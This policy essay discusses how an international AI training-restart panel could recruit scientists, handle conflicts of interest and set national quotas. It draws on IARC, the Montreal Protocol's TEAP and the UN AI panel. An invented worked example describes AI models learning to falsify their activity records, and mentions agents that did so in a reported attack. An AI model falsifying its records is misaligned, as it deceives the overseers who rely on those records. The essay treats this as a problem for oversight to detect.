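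During a halt, the body would have no such supply of training scientists. A seven-year limit would force it to replace three or four of its 24 each year, but by the middle estimate only 11 would join at all. The limit makes sense for testers, security engineers and safety-case assessors, but the body should let training scientists renew their terms for as long as the halt lasts. Panel members could have shorter terms than the staff, because states would want a regular chance to change who votes.

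### The Collin Burns case

The rules so far assume that people will suspect a former company scientist of helping her old employer. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns within days of choosing him to lead CAISSI (then called CAISI), for what seems to have been the opposite reason. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that he was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall. The Associated Press wrote that the government hired Burns as director and fired him within days. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party, wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that the government had ousted Burns four days into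 his tenure (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called it a risk to the military's supply chain. Khanna wrote that many people believed this hostility had cost Burns the job. If they are right, Burns lost the job because of his connection with Anthropic, whether or not anyone thought he would favour the company.

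Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out too. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who heads the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since. The department said in July it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre still had none. In October the White House was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its control, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

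An international body would be more exposed to this than a national one, because any member government might fall out with a company and then distrust everyone who had worked there. China could object to former OpenAI staff, for example, or the United States to former DeepSeek staff. Conflict-of-interest rules don't protect against this, since Burns could have sold all his shares and still lost the job. His case would also deter recruits, since a scientist could give up $4.4 million in unvested shares and then lose her post after four days. The body could offer recruits fixed-term contracts that only proven misconduct could end early, with the full term's pay due if a government forced them out.

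## Using company scientists without giving them a vote

Recruits from the companies would have to resign, sell their shares and risk the treatment Collin Burns received. The body could ask much less of a scientist who stayed at her company and only answered the panel's questions. She would keep her salary and unvested shares, but she would have reason to want her company's request approved, so the panel would have to learn from her without giving her a vote. Two long-running international bodies have handled experts with conflicts of interest in opposite ways.

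### Cancer experts who may speak but not judge

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes Working Groups of scientists to judge whether chemicals and other exposures can cause cancer. Some of the people who know a chemical best work for the companies that make it. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for these reviews, only Working Group members classify the evidence, and IARC chooses them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

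An expert with critical knowledge and a disqualifying conflict of interest may attend as an Invited Specialist. Invited Specialists may join the discussions and help write the section on exposure, which covers matters such as how industry makes a chemical and how many people come into contact with it. They may not chair the meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the classification. On a restart panel, a company scientist in this role could describe how a training method works but could not write the panel's assessment of whether the results show the method is safe.

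IARC puts observers in a separate category and lets them speak only when the chair invites them. One observer at a 2018 meeting, Daniele Wikoff, worked for a consulting firm, and the American Beverage Association paid for her travel and for the firm's comments, according to IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018). IARC publishes the names of all participants about two months before a meeting and forbids observers and outsiders to lobby them. A restart body would need a similar ban, and all contact between the companies and panel members would need to go through its staff.

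IARC uses Invited Specialists sparingly. Two attended the 2018 meeting alongside 21 members, according to IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019). A year later, 13 scientists met to review a group of industrial chemicals, and IARC's *List of Participants* (2019) includes no Invited Specialists.

IARC can manage without company experts partly because it relies on public evidence. It considers unpublished studies of products such as pesticides only if enough information becomes public for outsiders to check their quality and look for selective reporting. Members can therefore check much of what an Invited Specialist tells them against the published record. A restart panel considering a single company's request, however, would often be asking about records that only that company holds.

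IARC defines Invited Specialists as people whose conflicts of interest should keep them from "developing or influencing" the evaluations, yet it lets them join the discussions that lead to those evaluations. Someone who knows more than everyone else in the room can sway a decision without voting on it. A restart panel should hear company scientists and then ask them to leave before its members deliberate.

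The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, objected to IARC's 2019 rules on other grounds. It complained that other authoritative bodies submit their conclusions to expert peer review and that IARC's rules fell short of this. IARC's advisers thought its process was already stricter than a journal's, because several members review each draft before the whole group does. Both can be right, since the reviewers belong to the group whose work they are checking. Infante's *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* defends the programme and stresses that IARC vets its members for conflicts of interest.

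Members without company ties can still have a stake in the outcome. A scientist may be judging her own study, so IARC requires someone who did not work on the study to lead its discussion. A restart body would need the same rule for its tests. If a company disputed a test it had failed, the test's designer should explain it, but someone else should judge whether the objection was sound.

### Industry experts as full members

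The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) tells governments whether industries can do without a particular chemical. Mostafa Tolba, who then headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), allowed the panel to recruit heavily from industry so that it could consider new technology not yet described in journals. In a history of its work, TEAP (2007) reports that 47% of its contributors since 1989 had come from industry, more than from any other group.

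These experts write and approve TEAP's reports, but governments make the decisions. For example, a government can request an exemption for a "critical" use of methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in soil. The government must first determine that going without the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that no feasible alternative exists, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. A TEAP committee then examines the request and asks for any missing information. TEAP recommends the exemption, or reports that it is unable to recommend it or unable to assess it. The treaty's member governments make the final decision together.

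A restart panel should also be able to answer "unable to assess". Without that option, members who did not understand a company's evidence would have to approve a run they could not judge or refuse one that might be safe. The company would then have to provide better evidence, and the halt would continue in the meantime.

TEAP's advice was credible partly because it often went against its members' commercial interests. By its own account, its experts repeatedly agreed that industry could stop using the chemicals sooner. Employees of companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, could not join in 1989 and 1990. They were invited later, once their companies supported further cuts and were developing substitutes. The co-chairs of the committee on medical inhalers, some of which used CFCs, called the drug companies' employees "remarkably independent". TEAP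 also reports that it had more trouble enforcing its code of conduct on government employees and their consultants than on people from industry.

TEAP was describing itself, but governments still use it, and it published its latest progress report in May (TEAP 2026). Its critics focus on methyl bromide. Jonathan Banks, who had co-chaired the committee on that chemical, wrote that the committee became a target of "aggressive business interests intent on dominating the debate", and that governments supported restructuring it. Gareau (2010), a sociologist at Boston College, argues that industry largely dominates the representation of civil society in ozone politics, especially when the science is uncertain.

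The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's background paper *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) shows that the committee's procedures at the time did little to reassure outsiders. Eleven of the committee's 39 members had served for ten years or more. Members had to step aside from requests in which they had a financial or professional interest, but the co-chairs kept the declaration forms. Governments had called for full transparency about how the experts reached their recommendations.

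The governments' final say provided some protection. In March 2004 they rejected American demands for larger exemptions, according to *Methyl Bromide in Montreal* by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network. TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024) shows that the committee was still reviewing requests twenty years later.

TEAP's rules are now stricter. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes each member's declaration on its *TEAP Members* page. For example, Ray Gluckman, a refrigeration consultant, lists trade associations and companies among his clients. Under the Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, reports must reflect minority views, and members who step aside from a subject may still answer questions about it. TEAP can therefore treat a member with a conflict much as IARC treats an Invited Specialist.

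A restart panel would be unwise to copy TEAP's membership. Many of TEAP's industry experts worked for companies that could adopt or sell substitutes, so a faster phase-out did not always threaten their employers, whereas the frontier developers all want to train larger models. TEAP also treats working against the phase-out as a conflict of interest, which makes sense because governments have already agreed on that goal. A restart panel must be free to approve or refuse, so it could not define conflicts of interest that way. And if its vote were final, governments could not correct the result if one industry dominated the panel, although they could with methyl bromide.

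### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative before the UN settled the rules for its own panel, combines parts of both approaches. It proposes an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current employment in industry or government and no significant consulting income from either. Former employees of either could serve. A council of 40 member states would approve the committee's members and its annual report.

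Current company staff would contribute through an industry advisory council and through working groups. The council, with members from large developers and smaller firms, would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Morse and colleagues expect that companies would share more if the meetings were regular. The committee could also appoint up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society to each of four working groups. Each group would have 15 to 20 members and write reports on subjects such as AI's capabilities and risks.

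| | IARC's Invited Specialists | TEAP's industry members | Industry-tied experts in the Oxford working groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join discussions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help draft conclusions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on numbers | Only when necessary | No limit on industry's share | At most three per group |
| Who has the last word | The Working Group, without them | Governments | The council of states |

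With at most three company scientists in a group of 15 to 20, outsiders would hold at least 80% of the places. But on a question about large training runs, those three might be the only members who had worked on one, and the rest might accept their draft. The limit would therefore do more to stop company scientists from controlling a vote than from controlling the text. For a restart decision, IARC's ban on drafting conclusions is safer.

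Morse and colleagues would let the industry council add a footnote to the annual report, but only if its members agreed unanimously. That would prevent one company from using the report to complain. On a restart panel, the same rule would also silence a company that had noticed a flaw in a rival's evidence, which is the company the panel would most want to hear from.

### Whether the panel would notice a misleading answer

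If states went further than the Oxford proposal and also barred former employees, the panel would have to question company scientists without any members who had done the same work. Neither IARC nor TEAP shows how well that would go, because IARC relies on public evidence and TEAP has industry experts among its members.

Outsiders can catch a false statement about a record if they have the record. An omission is harder to catch, because someone has to know what is missing. Collins needed a critic inside LIGO to prompt his question about power recycling. A sincere mistake is the hardest to catch, because the witness believes her answer and no penalty would deter her. A panel without frontier experience would probably miss many omissions and most sincere mistakes unless other people could challenge the witness or test her claims.

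A specialist from a rival company would know where to look for faults, but she would have a motive to invent them as well as find them, because delay would hurt her competitor. The body could require every objection to name a record or experiment that would settle it, and publish how many of each company's objections proved right. To protect the applicant's secrets, the specialist should see only a short description of the claim, and the body's staff should examine the records.

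Each review would not take much of a company specialist's time. If four specialists each spent ten days on every review, twelve reviews a year would take 480 days of work, about as much as two full-time staff do. Experts on TEAP, the Montreal Protocol's technical panel, contribute more than 4,000 days a year without payment from the treaty.

Specialists from rival companies would be far less useful when the panel considers a general restart, because all the companies would gain from it. In that case, the panel should call former employees, academics and people who oppose a restart. For any request, it should also be able to interview the applicant's staff without their managers present, and states should protect those staff from dismissal.

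Signed written answers would make lying riskier. An international body can't normally prosecute anyone, so states would have to make false answers a crime under their own laws. The body should ask for facts its staff can check. "List every run in the past year in which a model altered its records" is better than "Does the model behave honestly?", which a lawyer could answer without revealing anything. Both an executive and the engineer who did the work should sign.

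Companies would sometimes refuse to let the panel publish what it had learned. In 2004 TEAP suggested a rule for cases where a report could not avoid revealing confidential information. The government that had supplied the information would either allow disclosure or have TEAP report without it. A restart applicant could face the same choice, so that no approval would rest on a claim that other governments had never seen. The company could still keep its code and data secret, as long as the panel could describe the evidence and what it showed.

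Technical staff could also repeat the applicant's tests. By the MIRI figures, a trial of 10²² operations would take them about a week on sixteen chips. They could not repeat the full run, because the halt forbids it. Repeating the tests would therefore catch errors in the small experiments but would not show whether the results hold for a model a thousand times larger.

Members who disagree should publish their reasons and state what result would change their minds. IARC aims for consensus and does not release its drafts because it thinks they would give a misleading impression of the group's views. This approach suits an assessment of published research better than a vote on secret evidence, where a dissent may be the only sign to outsiders that the evidence was weak. A signed dissent could bring pressure from the member's own government, but if votes are public anyway, publishing the reasons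 adds little to that risk.

### A disputed claim about tampering

In this invented example, Company A wants to restart a training run. It claims its new training method does not teach models to falsify their activity records, which some agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to do. It trained three trial models with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and each falsified its records in one test out of 1,000. Since the rate did not rise with the number of operations, Company A forecasts the same rate for the full run of 10²⁵ operations.

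The staff send a two-page summary to a specialist at Company B. She replies that, in her experience, models learn to falsify records when their training includes tasks they can't complete honestly. She asks whether Company A left such tasks out of its trials.

The staff put the question to Company A in writing, and the engineer who ran the trials signed the answer. He had removed about 4% of the tasks because none of the trial models could solve them, but the full run would include them because a larger model might solve some. The company had called the trial tasks "representative", and he had believed this.

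The staff then repeat the smallest trial with the missing tasks restored. The new model falsifies its records in 18 tests out of 1,000, far too many to be chance. Company A adds a penalty for falsification, and the number falls to two when the trial is run again. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as seven in 1,000, and the result still comes from a small model.

The panel questions both companies' scientists, asks them to leave, and votes 15 to 10 to approve only the first tenth of the run. The ten who voted no argue in a published dissent that the penalty may have taught the model to falsify records that the test doesn't check. They ask the staff to keep a second copy of the records where the model can't access it, and to compare the two. The majority makes that comparison a condition of the next stage.

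Without Company B's specialist, the staff would probably have repeated the trial with the same tasks missing and got the same reassuring result. One of the panel's own training scientists might have asked the same question, if the body had managed to recruit any. If Company B had also always removed those tasks from its own trials, its specialist would have had no reason to ask.

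## National quotas and selection on merit

If Company A were American, a government that disliked the panel's 15 to 10 vote would probably ask how many of the 15 were also American. States could limit the number of seats held by any one country's nationals to avoid that question. On a restart panel, such a limit would also exclude qualified people, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

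### Competence first, geography second

Article 101(3) of the UN Charter makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in hiring staff, and requires "due regard" for recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar rule in Article VII.D of its Statute. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reproduces the rule, which requires "technical competence", makes geography explicitly subject to that standard, and requires the agency to consider how much each member pays.

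Neither rule specifies how much competence an organisation may give up for a wider spread of nationalities. According to the UN record, the US delegation argued at a meeting of the General Assembly's budget committee that the UN could not sacrifice competence to improve the spread of nationalities faster. UN inspectors wrote in 1981 that the Assembly had repeatedly found the two aims consistent.

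National quotas and selection on merit are compatible when many people can do the job. The UN can find a good economist or lawyer in almost any country. In the middle estimate, the restart body would attract only 11 training scientists. If eight of them were American or Chinese, a wider spread of nationalities would mean turning some of those eight away.

### The UN's desirable ranges

The UN quantifies "due regard" by giving each member state a "desirable range" for the number of professional posts its nationals should hold. The United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) gives the formula, which starts from the number of posts that count, 3,600 at the end of 2017. The UN divides 40% of these equally among its 193 members, about 7.5 each. It allocates 55% in proportion to what countries pay into the regular budget and 5% in proportion to population.

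The midpoint of a country's range is the sum of its posts for membership, payments and population, and the limits lie 15% above and below it. Small countries get a wider range, with limits at least 4.8 posts from the midpoint and an upper limit of at least 14 posts. For example, a country that pays 2% of the budget and has 1% of the world's people would get 7.5 posts for membership, 39.6 for its payments and 1.8 for its population, giving it a midpoint of about 49 and a range of about 42 to 56.

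The ranges guide recruiters but do not reserve posts for anyone, and many countries fall outside them. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025) gives figures from late 2024:

| Country | Staff in posts that count | Desirable range |
|---|---|---|
| China | 152 | 413–558 |
| United States | 435 | 543–734 |
| Japan | 84 | 204–276 |
| Italy | 161 | 87–117 |
| Kenya | 88 | 5–22 |

The two countries with the most frontier developers both had too few staff. China had little more than a third of its minimum.

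In 1995 the IAEA stated that it had neither national quotas nor desirable ranges. In June 2025 Western Europeans made up 33% of its regular professional staff, North Americans 11% and people from the Far East 8%. Relative to what each region paid, the Far East was 52 people short and North America 31. The IAEA therefore has much the same gaps as the UN, which does set ranges. Location seems to matter too. Austria, where the IAEA has its headquarters, had 62 nationals on the professional staff, compared with 39 from China and 29 from Germany. A restart body with offices in California would probably employ many Americans for the same reason.

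### Caps and floors

A national cap is harder to get around than a range. The UN General Assembly resolution allows at most two members per nationality on the UN's 40-member AI panel, so the panel must include at least 20 nationalities. The resolution makes no exception for a field of expertise that would otherwise go uncovered, and it doesn't specify how to count people with two passports.

Under the European Commission regulation, the EU's Scientific Panel should have between one and three nationals from each EU member state and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. With 30 countries, the minimum accounts for half of the panel's 60 seats. The minimum applies only if the country has an applicant who meets the criteria and the panel can still cover the relevant areas of expertise. The Commission could therefore leave out a country whose only applicants worked in a field that already had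 enough experts.

The maximum per country seems firmer than the minimum, because the regulation's introductory text applies the limit of three "in any event". But the limit covers only European nationals, who must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. On a panel of 60, up to 12 seats can go to other nationals with no limit per country, so in theory Americans could hold all 12.

A minimum quota with these conditions reduces the panel's competence only slightly, because it is waived when nobody suitable applies. A cap can reduce it a great deal, because a limit of two members per country excludes a third American however badly the panel needs her.

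### Who gets international posts, and how they behave

Governments compete for senior international posts. The UN Secretariat had about 80 top posts at any one time between 1947 and 2007. Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland held the most relative to population, and China held far fewer than its population would suggest. A country's investment in diplomacy predicted its share of these posts more reliably than its economy or military spending did, even after allowing for differences in education and corruption.

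Early advantages in UN staffing have lasted. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell from 18% of the world's population in 1965 to 13% in 2005, but their share of top UN posts rose from 41% to 45%. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's share of the staff rose when one of its nationals ran the agency. A single post can also stay with one country for years. All four heads of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs since 2007 have been Chinese men, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). Without some limit, an international AI safety body's first director could influence its mix of nationalities for decades.

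It is harder to establish whether international staff favour their own countries once in post. *What international bureaucrats really want* (Ege, 2020) reviewed 39 journal articles and found that most describe international officials as behaving responsibly. The officials seemed less self-interested than economic theories of bureaucracy predict. This is mildly reassuring, but few of them have to decide whether a rival country's companies may resume their main business.

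A worse precedent comes from the Cold War. In 1985 a US Senate committee claimed that about 800 Soviet citizens on the UN's staff reported directly to Soviet missions, and that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The committee was not neutral, but a restart panel facing a similar accusation would lose much of its authority even if nobody could prove the charge.

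A mixture of nationalities can also make a body more competent. Rules that tie posts to dues leave the poorest countries with the fewest staff, so organisations that work mainly in those countries lack people who know how things are done there. A restart panel with no Chinese members would have the same problem examining DeepSeek's records. It would need translations of the engineers' messages, and might not know which gaps in the records were normal at a Chinese company and which were suspicious.

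Recruiters seem to weigh ability. In 35 UN bodies between 1997 and 2015, the need to work effectively steadily influenced which countries staff came from, even as their staff became more representative of the world's population. But these organisations were large and could balance effectiveness and representation across hundreds of posts.

### A cap of two on a 40-seat panel

The nationalities of the people who train frontier models are harder to find out than their employers. Many scientists at American companies grew up in China, India, Europe or Canada. The following calculation therefore uses assumed shares for each nationality.

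Suppose 200 people are qualified for the panel and willing to serve, of whom 70 are American, 70 are Chinese and 60 come from other countries. If ability is distributed the same way in each group, the best 40 candidates would include, on average, 14 Americans, 14 Chinese and 12 others. These shares probably overstate how concentrated expertise is among Americans and Chinese for security engineers and safety-case assessors, and may understate it for training scientists.

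With a cap of two per nationality, 12 of the 14 Americans and 12 of the 14 Chinese would lose their places, leaving only 16 of the best 40. The body would have to find 24 replacements from other countries. It would then take 60% of those countries' 60 candidates, instead of the top 20%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shares:

| American and Chinese share of the 200 | Candidates from other countries | How many of the best 40 get a seat | Can other countries fill the remaining 36 seats? |
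|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 24 | Yes, with 36% of their candidates |
| 70% | 60 | 16 | Yes, with 60% of their candidates |
| 90% | 20 | 8 | No, 16 seats stay empty |

The cap also applies to the other countries. With at most two seats each, they could fill 36 seats only if at least 18 of them had qualified people. If all 60 candidates came from 12 countries, those countries could fill only 24 seats, and 12 would stay empty even in the middle row.

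Training scientists would be the worst affected. The illustrative panel of 25 had four, equivalent to about six on a panel of 40. If the same 70% share applied to the 11 who would join the body, about eight would be American or Chinese and three would be from elsewhere. To fill six seats, the panel would need all three from elsewhere and three from the United States and China. That would use three of the four seats open to Americans and Chinese, leaving one for all the testers, alignment researchers and security engineers from both countries.

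The UN's AI panel can work with a cap of two members per country because scientists in many countries can assess the published research it reviews, but far fewer people could judge a restart request.

### Counting workplaces or employers instead

States could base quotas on where candidates have worked instead of their nationality. A nationality cap would allow a 40-person panel of 20 nationalities whose members had all spent their careers in California. They might share the habits of California's AI industry, and some might depend on the US government for permission to stay in the country.

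A workplace cap would prevent that but would be even more restrictive. Suppose that 110 of the 200 candidates have worked mainly in the United States, 50 in China and 40 elsewhere. The best 40 would include 22, 10 and 8 from these groups. With a cap of two per country, only 12 of the best 40 would get a seat, and the body would have to take 36 of the 40 people who have worked elsewhere. An Indian scientist who had spent ten years at OpenAI would compete with Americans for the same two seats.

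A cap of two members per employer would be much milder. It would have to count former employers, since current company staff couldn't join the panel. If there were six frontier developers, the cap would allow 12 of their former employees, and a 40-seat version of the illustrative panel would need about 11 people with company experience. The cap would stop any one company from dominating while still letting the panel find the people it needed. It would not stop one country from dominating, because two Americans from each of 20 universities and institutes could fill every seat.

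### Leaving the technical staff out of the cap

If a cap of two per country applied to the 150 technical staff, only four could be American or Chinese, and the other 146 would have to come from at least 73 other countries. Of the 44 recruits with company experience in the middle estimate, about 31 would be American or Chinese if the 70% share held. The body could employ only four of those 31, plus the 13 from elsewhere, so it would have 17 such recruits for its 47 posts.

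The UN's formula for desirable ranges would suit the staff better. Suppose that 100 states join the agreement, and that the United States and China, with 4% and 17% of the population respectively, each pay 20% of the budget. For 150 posts, the formula gives a midpoint of about 17 posts for Americans and 18 for Chinese, with upper limits of about 22 and 23. The two countries could therefore fill up to 45 posts without exceeding their ranges, which is enough for all 31 staff with company experience and 14 others. Since the ranges are only a guide, the body could go a little over them to hire a scarce specialist.

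A panel with many nationalities would not reassure anyone if American and Chinese staff wrote everything its members read. Limiting how many of them the body hired would not fix this. The body could instead choose a leader for each review who is not a national of the applicant's country, and require both American and Chinese scientists to sign the main findings or explain their disagreement in writing. A tester who softened the evidence against her own country's company would then face review by a colleague from the rival country.

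### Consent and its price

The best argument for a national cap is that states would not agree to the body without one. A government that gives up frontier training, or lets the body decide on others' training, will want assurance that no rival controls the vote. States make similar demands even about ordinary UN jobs. In 2021 Singapore, on behalf of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, asked that the UN's staff reflect its international character, according to a United Nations summary of the debate. Few governments would ask for less from a panel that could approve or refuse a training run.

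Opponents could reply that national limits encourage members to represent their countries instead of judging the evidence. This objection has some merit, since a member who knows she holds one of two Chinese seats may feel she owes something to the government whose quota let her in. But governments would pay attention to members' nationalities even without a cap, just as the White House took Collin Burns's time at Anthropic into account. A cap would at least limit how many members they found from any one country.

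A second objection is that a cap of two members per country would not produce the intended balance, because it treats every country alike while governments think in terms of alliances. Most of the senior UN posts that Americans lost after the 1960s went to citizens of early US allies. On the capped panel, if 24 of the 36 members from outside the US and China came from US allies, they and the two Americans would have 26 votes, five more than a majority, while China would have two. China might overestimate the danger of being outvoted by this bloc, because the UN voting records of the United States and its early allies have drifted apart since the 1980s. But it would have little reason to stake its AI industry on those allies voting independently.

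A higher cap for the two countries with most of the expertise would deal with both the lost competence and the imbalance. The next table uses the same 200 candidates, 70% of whom are American or Chinese, and gives each country the same cap.

| Cap for the United States and China, each | American and Chinese members together | How many of the best 40 get a seat | Share of other countries' candidates needed |
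|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 60% |
| 5 | 10 | 22 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 33% |
| None | 28 | 40 | 20% |

Ten members each is the highest equal cap that would leave the two countries' combined votes short of the 21 needed for a majority. It would admit 32 of the best 40 candidates, twice as many as a cap of two. Other countries would dislike having half of the panel come from two states and would probably ask for a lower cap. Five each would be a plausible compromise, but it would readmit only six of the 24 candidates excluded by the cap of two.

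Equal numbers of Americans and Chinese matter more than the exact figure, because most requests would come from American or Chinese companies. With ten seats each, having members step aside from requests by companies from their own country would make things worse, though states might want such a rule, much like the World Trade Organization's, which normally keeps citizens of the disputing governments off a panel. If the ten Americans stepped aside from an American company's request, the Chinese share of the votes would rise from a quarter to a third. If both groups stepped aside, the panel would lose most of its training scientists. If both stayed and voted along national lines, their votes would cancel out, and the company would need the support of 11 of the other 20 members.

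The cap could also have an exception, like the conditions on the EU's floor. If a field such as large-scale training would otherwise have too few members, the body could appoint one extra American and one extra Chinese specialist, and name the fields and the candidates it had considered. Adding them in pairs would keep the balance between the two countries, but would sometimes give a seat to someone the panel needed less.

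States would still have to decide who counts as American or Chinese. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a scientist who was born in Shanghai and became a US citizen would take an American seat. The US government might not regard her as American, and the Chinese government certainly wouldn't regard her as Chinese. She might also be the only candidate who had trained large models in both countries. Counting each member by the passport they held when the halt began would at least stop governments from granting citizenship to fill a seat.

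## Making Global South representation effective

A cap on American and Chinese seats doesn't determine who fills the others, and Britons, Germans and Canadians could take them all. Many governments would want some to go to the Global South, which here means developing countries, as the United Nations uses the term. This includes China, although it has frontier developers of its own.

### Why these countries would ask for seats

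A halt would bind countries that have never trained a frontier model. Under the MIRI draft, a university in Nairobi or São Paulo with $500,000 worth of chips could need an international body's permission for its own research.

The panel's decisions would also affect these countries. If an approved model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm could reach countries that had no part in building the model. If the panel refused a safe model, a country short of doctors might lose more from the delay than a rich one. These concerns favor opposite decisions, so Global South members might not vote as a bloc.

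The consent of Global South governments would also affect compliance. A company whose run the panel had refused could look for a country outside the agreement with enough chips and electricity to host it. The United Arab Emirates might be able to offer both, but Malawi could not, so this argument supports seats for only a few Global South countries. The case for seating the rest depends on fairness and on whether they would trust the panel.

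The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, offers some evidence that representation affects trust. One insider told Standring and Lidskog (2021), in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, that six well-chosen European men could write a very good climate report, but that it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representative. That is one person's opinion, but a restart panel would ask governments to accept much more than a report.

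### Whether a seat without expertise is worth having

Appointing someone to the panel doesn't give them an understanding of how a frontier training run can go wrong. Suppose states reserved ten of the panel's 25 seats for developing countries other than China. If some of those members couldn't follow an argument about a company's forecast, they would have to vote as their government, the staff or a trusted colleague advised. The panel would look representative, but the same few specialists would make the decision. It might also approve a dangerous run because fewer members could spot a flaw in the forecast.

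Most of the 25 seats in the illustrative plan don't require frontier experience. Eighteen are for testers, security engineers and others who can learn their work outside the companies. Ten of those 18 could go to people from the Global South with little loss of competence, provided that enough qualified people applied. The UN's AI panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, or about 65 for each seat. But probably only a small fraction of those applicants could test a model for hidden abilities.

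Some Global South scientists also know how to train large models. Leslie Teo, a member of the UN panel, leads work in Singapore on SEA-LION, which the United Nations describes as Southeast Asia's largest open-source language model. The model is far from the frontier, but building it involves many of the choices that a restart applicant would have to defend.

Members from more regions might also ask questions that a Californian would not. A safeguard that blocks requests for help with a weapon in English may fail in Hausa or Tamil, and only someone who knows the language can check. The body could hire such people as technical staff, though, so this isn't a strong reason to give them votes.

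The best argument for reserved seats is that the panel might have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a question of expertise. It would then be hard to defend a panel with no members from the countries where most people live. If governments instead defined the acceptable risk in the agreement itself, where every state would have a say, the case for reserved seats would be weaker and would rest mainly on trust.

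### What the UN panel's member list shows

By nationality, 21 of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel come from developing countries, if Mexico and Türkiye count as developing. At least six of the 21 work at universities in rich countries:

- Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, in Luxembourg
- Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, in the United States
- Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt, in Switzerland
- Hoda Heidari of Iran, in the United States
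- Rita Orji of Nigeria, in Canada
- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, in the United States

| Members counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Nationals of developing countries | 21 |
| Without the six at universities in rich countries | 15 |
| Also without the two Chinese members | 13 |
| Also without the members from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | 11 |

The 11 include Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. They also include three people whose UN biographies don't give a place of work, so the true figure may be lower.

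Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted the panel's members again by where they live and work. Africa's total fell from eight to three, while the United States had nine and Britain four. He sees these figures as a sign of Africa's brain drain, but also argues that people who move abroad keep their identities and bring wider experience to the panel.

Nationality and workplace both matter for a restart panel. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton is more likely than one in Dakar to know people who have trained frontier models. But she may depend on an American university for her salary, and her own government might not think she understands its situation. Workplace is also an imperfect measure. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, works in Kenya, but for Microsoft.

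The IPCC lists both citizenship and country of work for its latest authors. Half are citizens of Global South countries, but only 42% work there (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Of the 59 authors who work in Britain, 28 are foreign citizens. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors at its institutions, but only five authors are Saudi citizens.

A restart body could use both measures. For example, it could require at least half of the members in Global South seats to have worked in a developing country for five of the past ten years. The rest could come from the diaspora, which probably has most of the Global South's frontier experience.

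### What the climate panel's experience shows

People at Global South institutions made up 11% of authors on the IPCC's first assessment in 1990 and 38% on its sixth, finished in 2023 (Tandon 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*). Their share on the seventh is 42%, a rise of 31 percentage points since the first, 35 years earlier.

Other counts differ. IPCC (2025) reported that 51% of the 664 experts for the seventh assessment, and 44% of those for the sixth, came from developing countries or economies in transition, a group that includes several former communist states in Europe. Gulf Times reported 35% for the sixth assessment. A treaty that promised the Global South half of the seats would need to specify which countries count and how their share is measured.

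The share of Global South experts also depends on the subject. Of the 97 experts the IPCC chose for a special report on cities, 54.6% came from developing countries and economies in transition. The working group on physical science has consistently had the lowest share of Global South authors, probably because fewer countries can afford large climate models. A restart panel would be more like the physical science group.

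One IPCC insider told Standring and Lidskog that a group filled its places by voting for the best-qualified scientists, then adding people for regional balance, and keeping roughly the last 20% of places for missing disciplines. A restart body should choose its scarce specialists first, because it may not find anyone to fill a gap in large-scale training expertise at the end.

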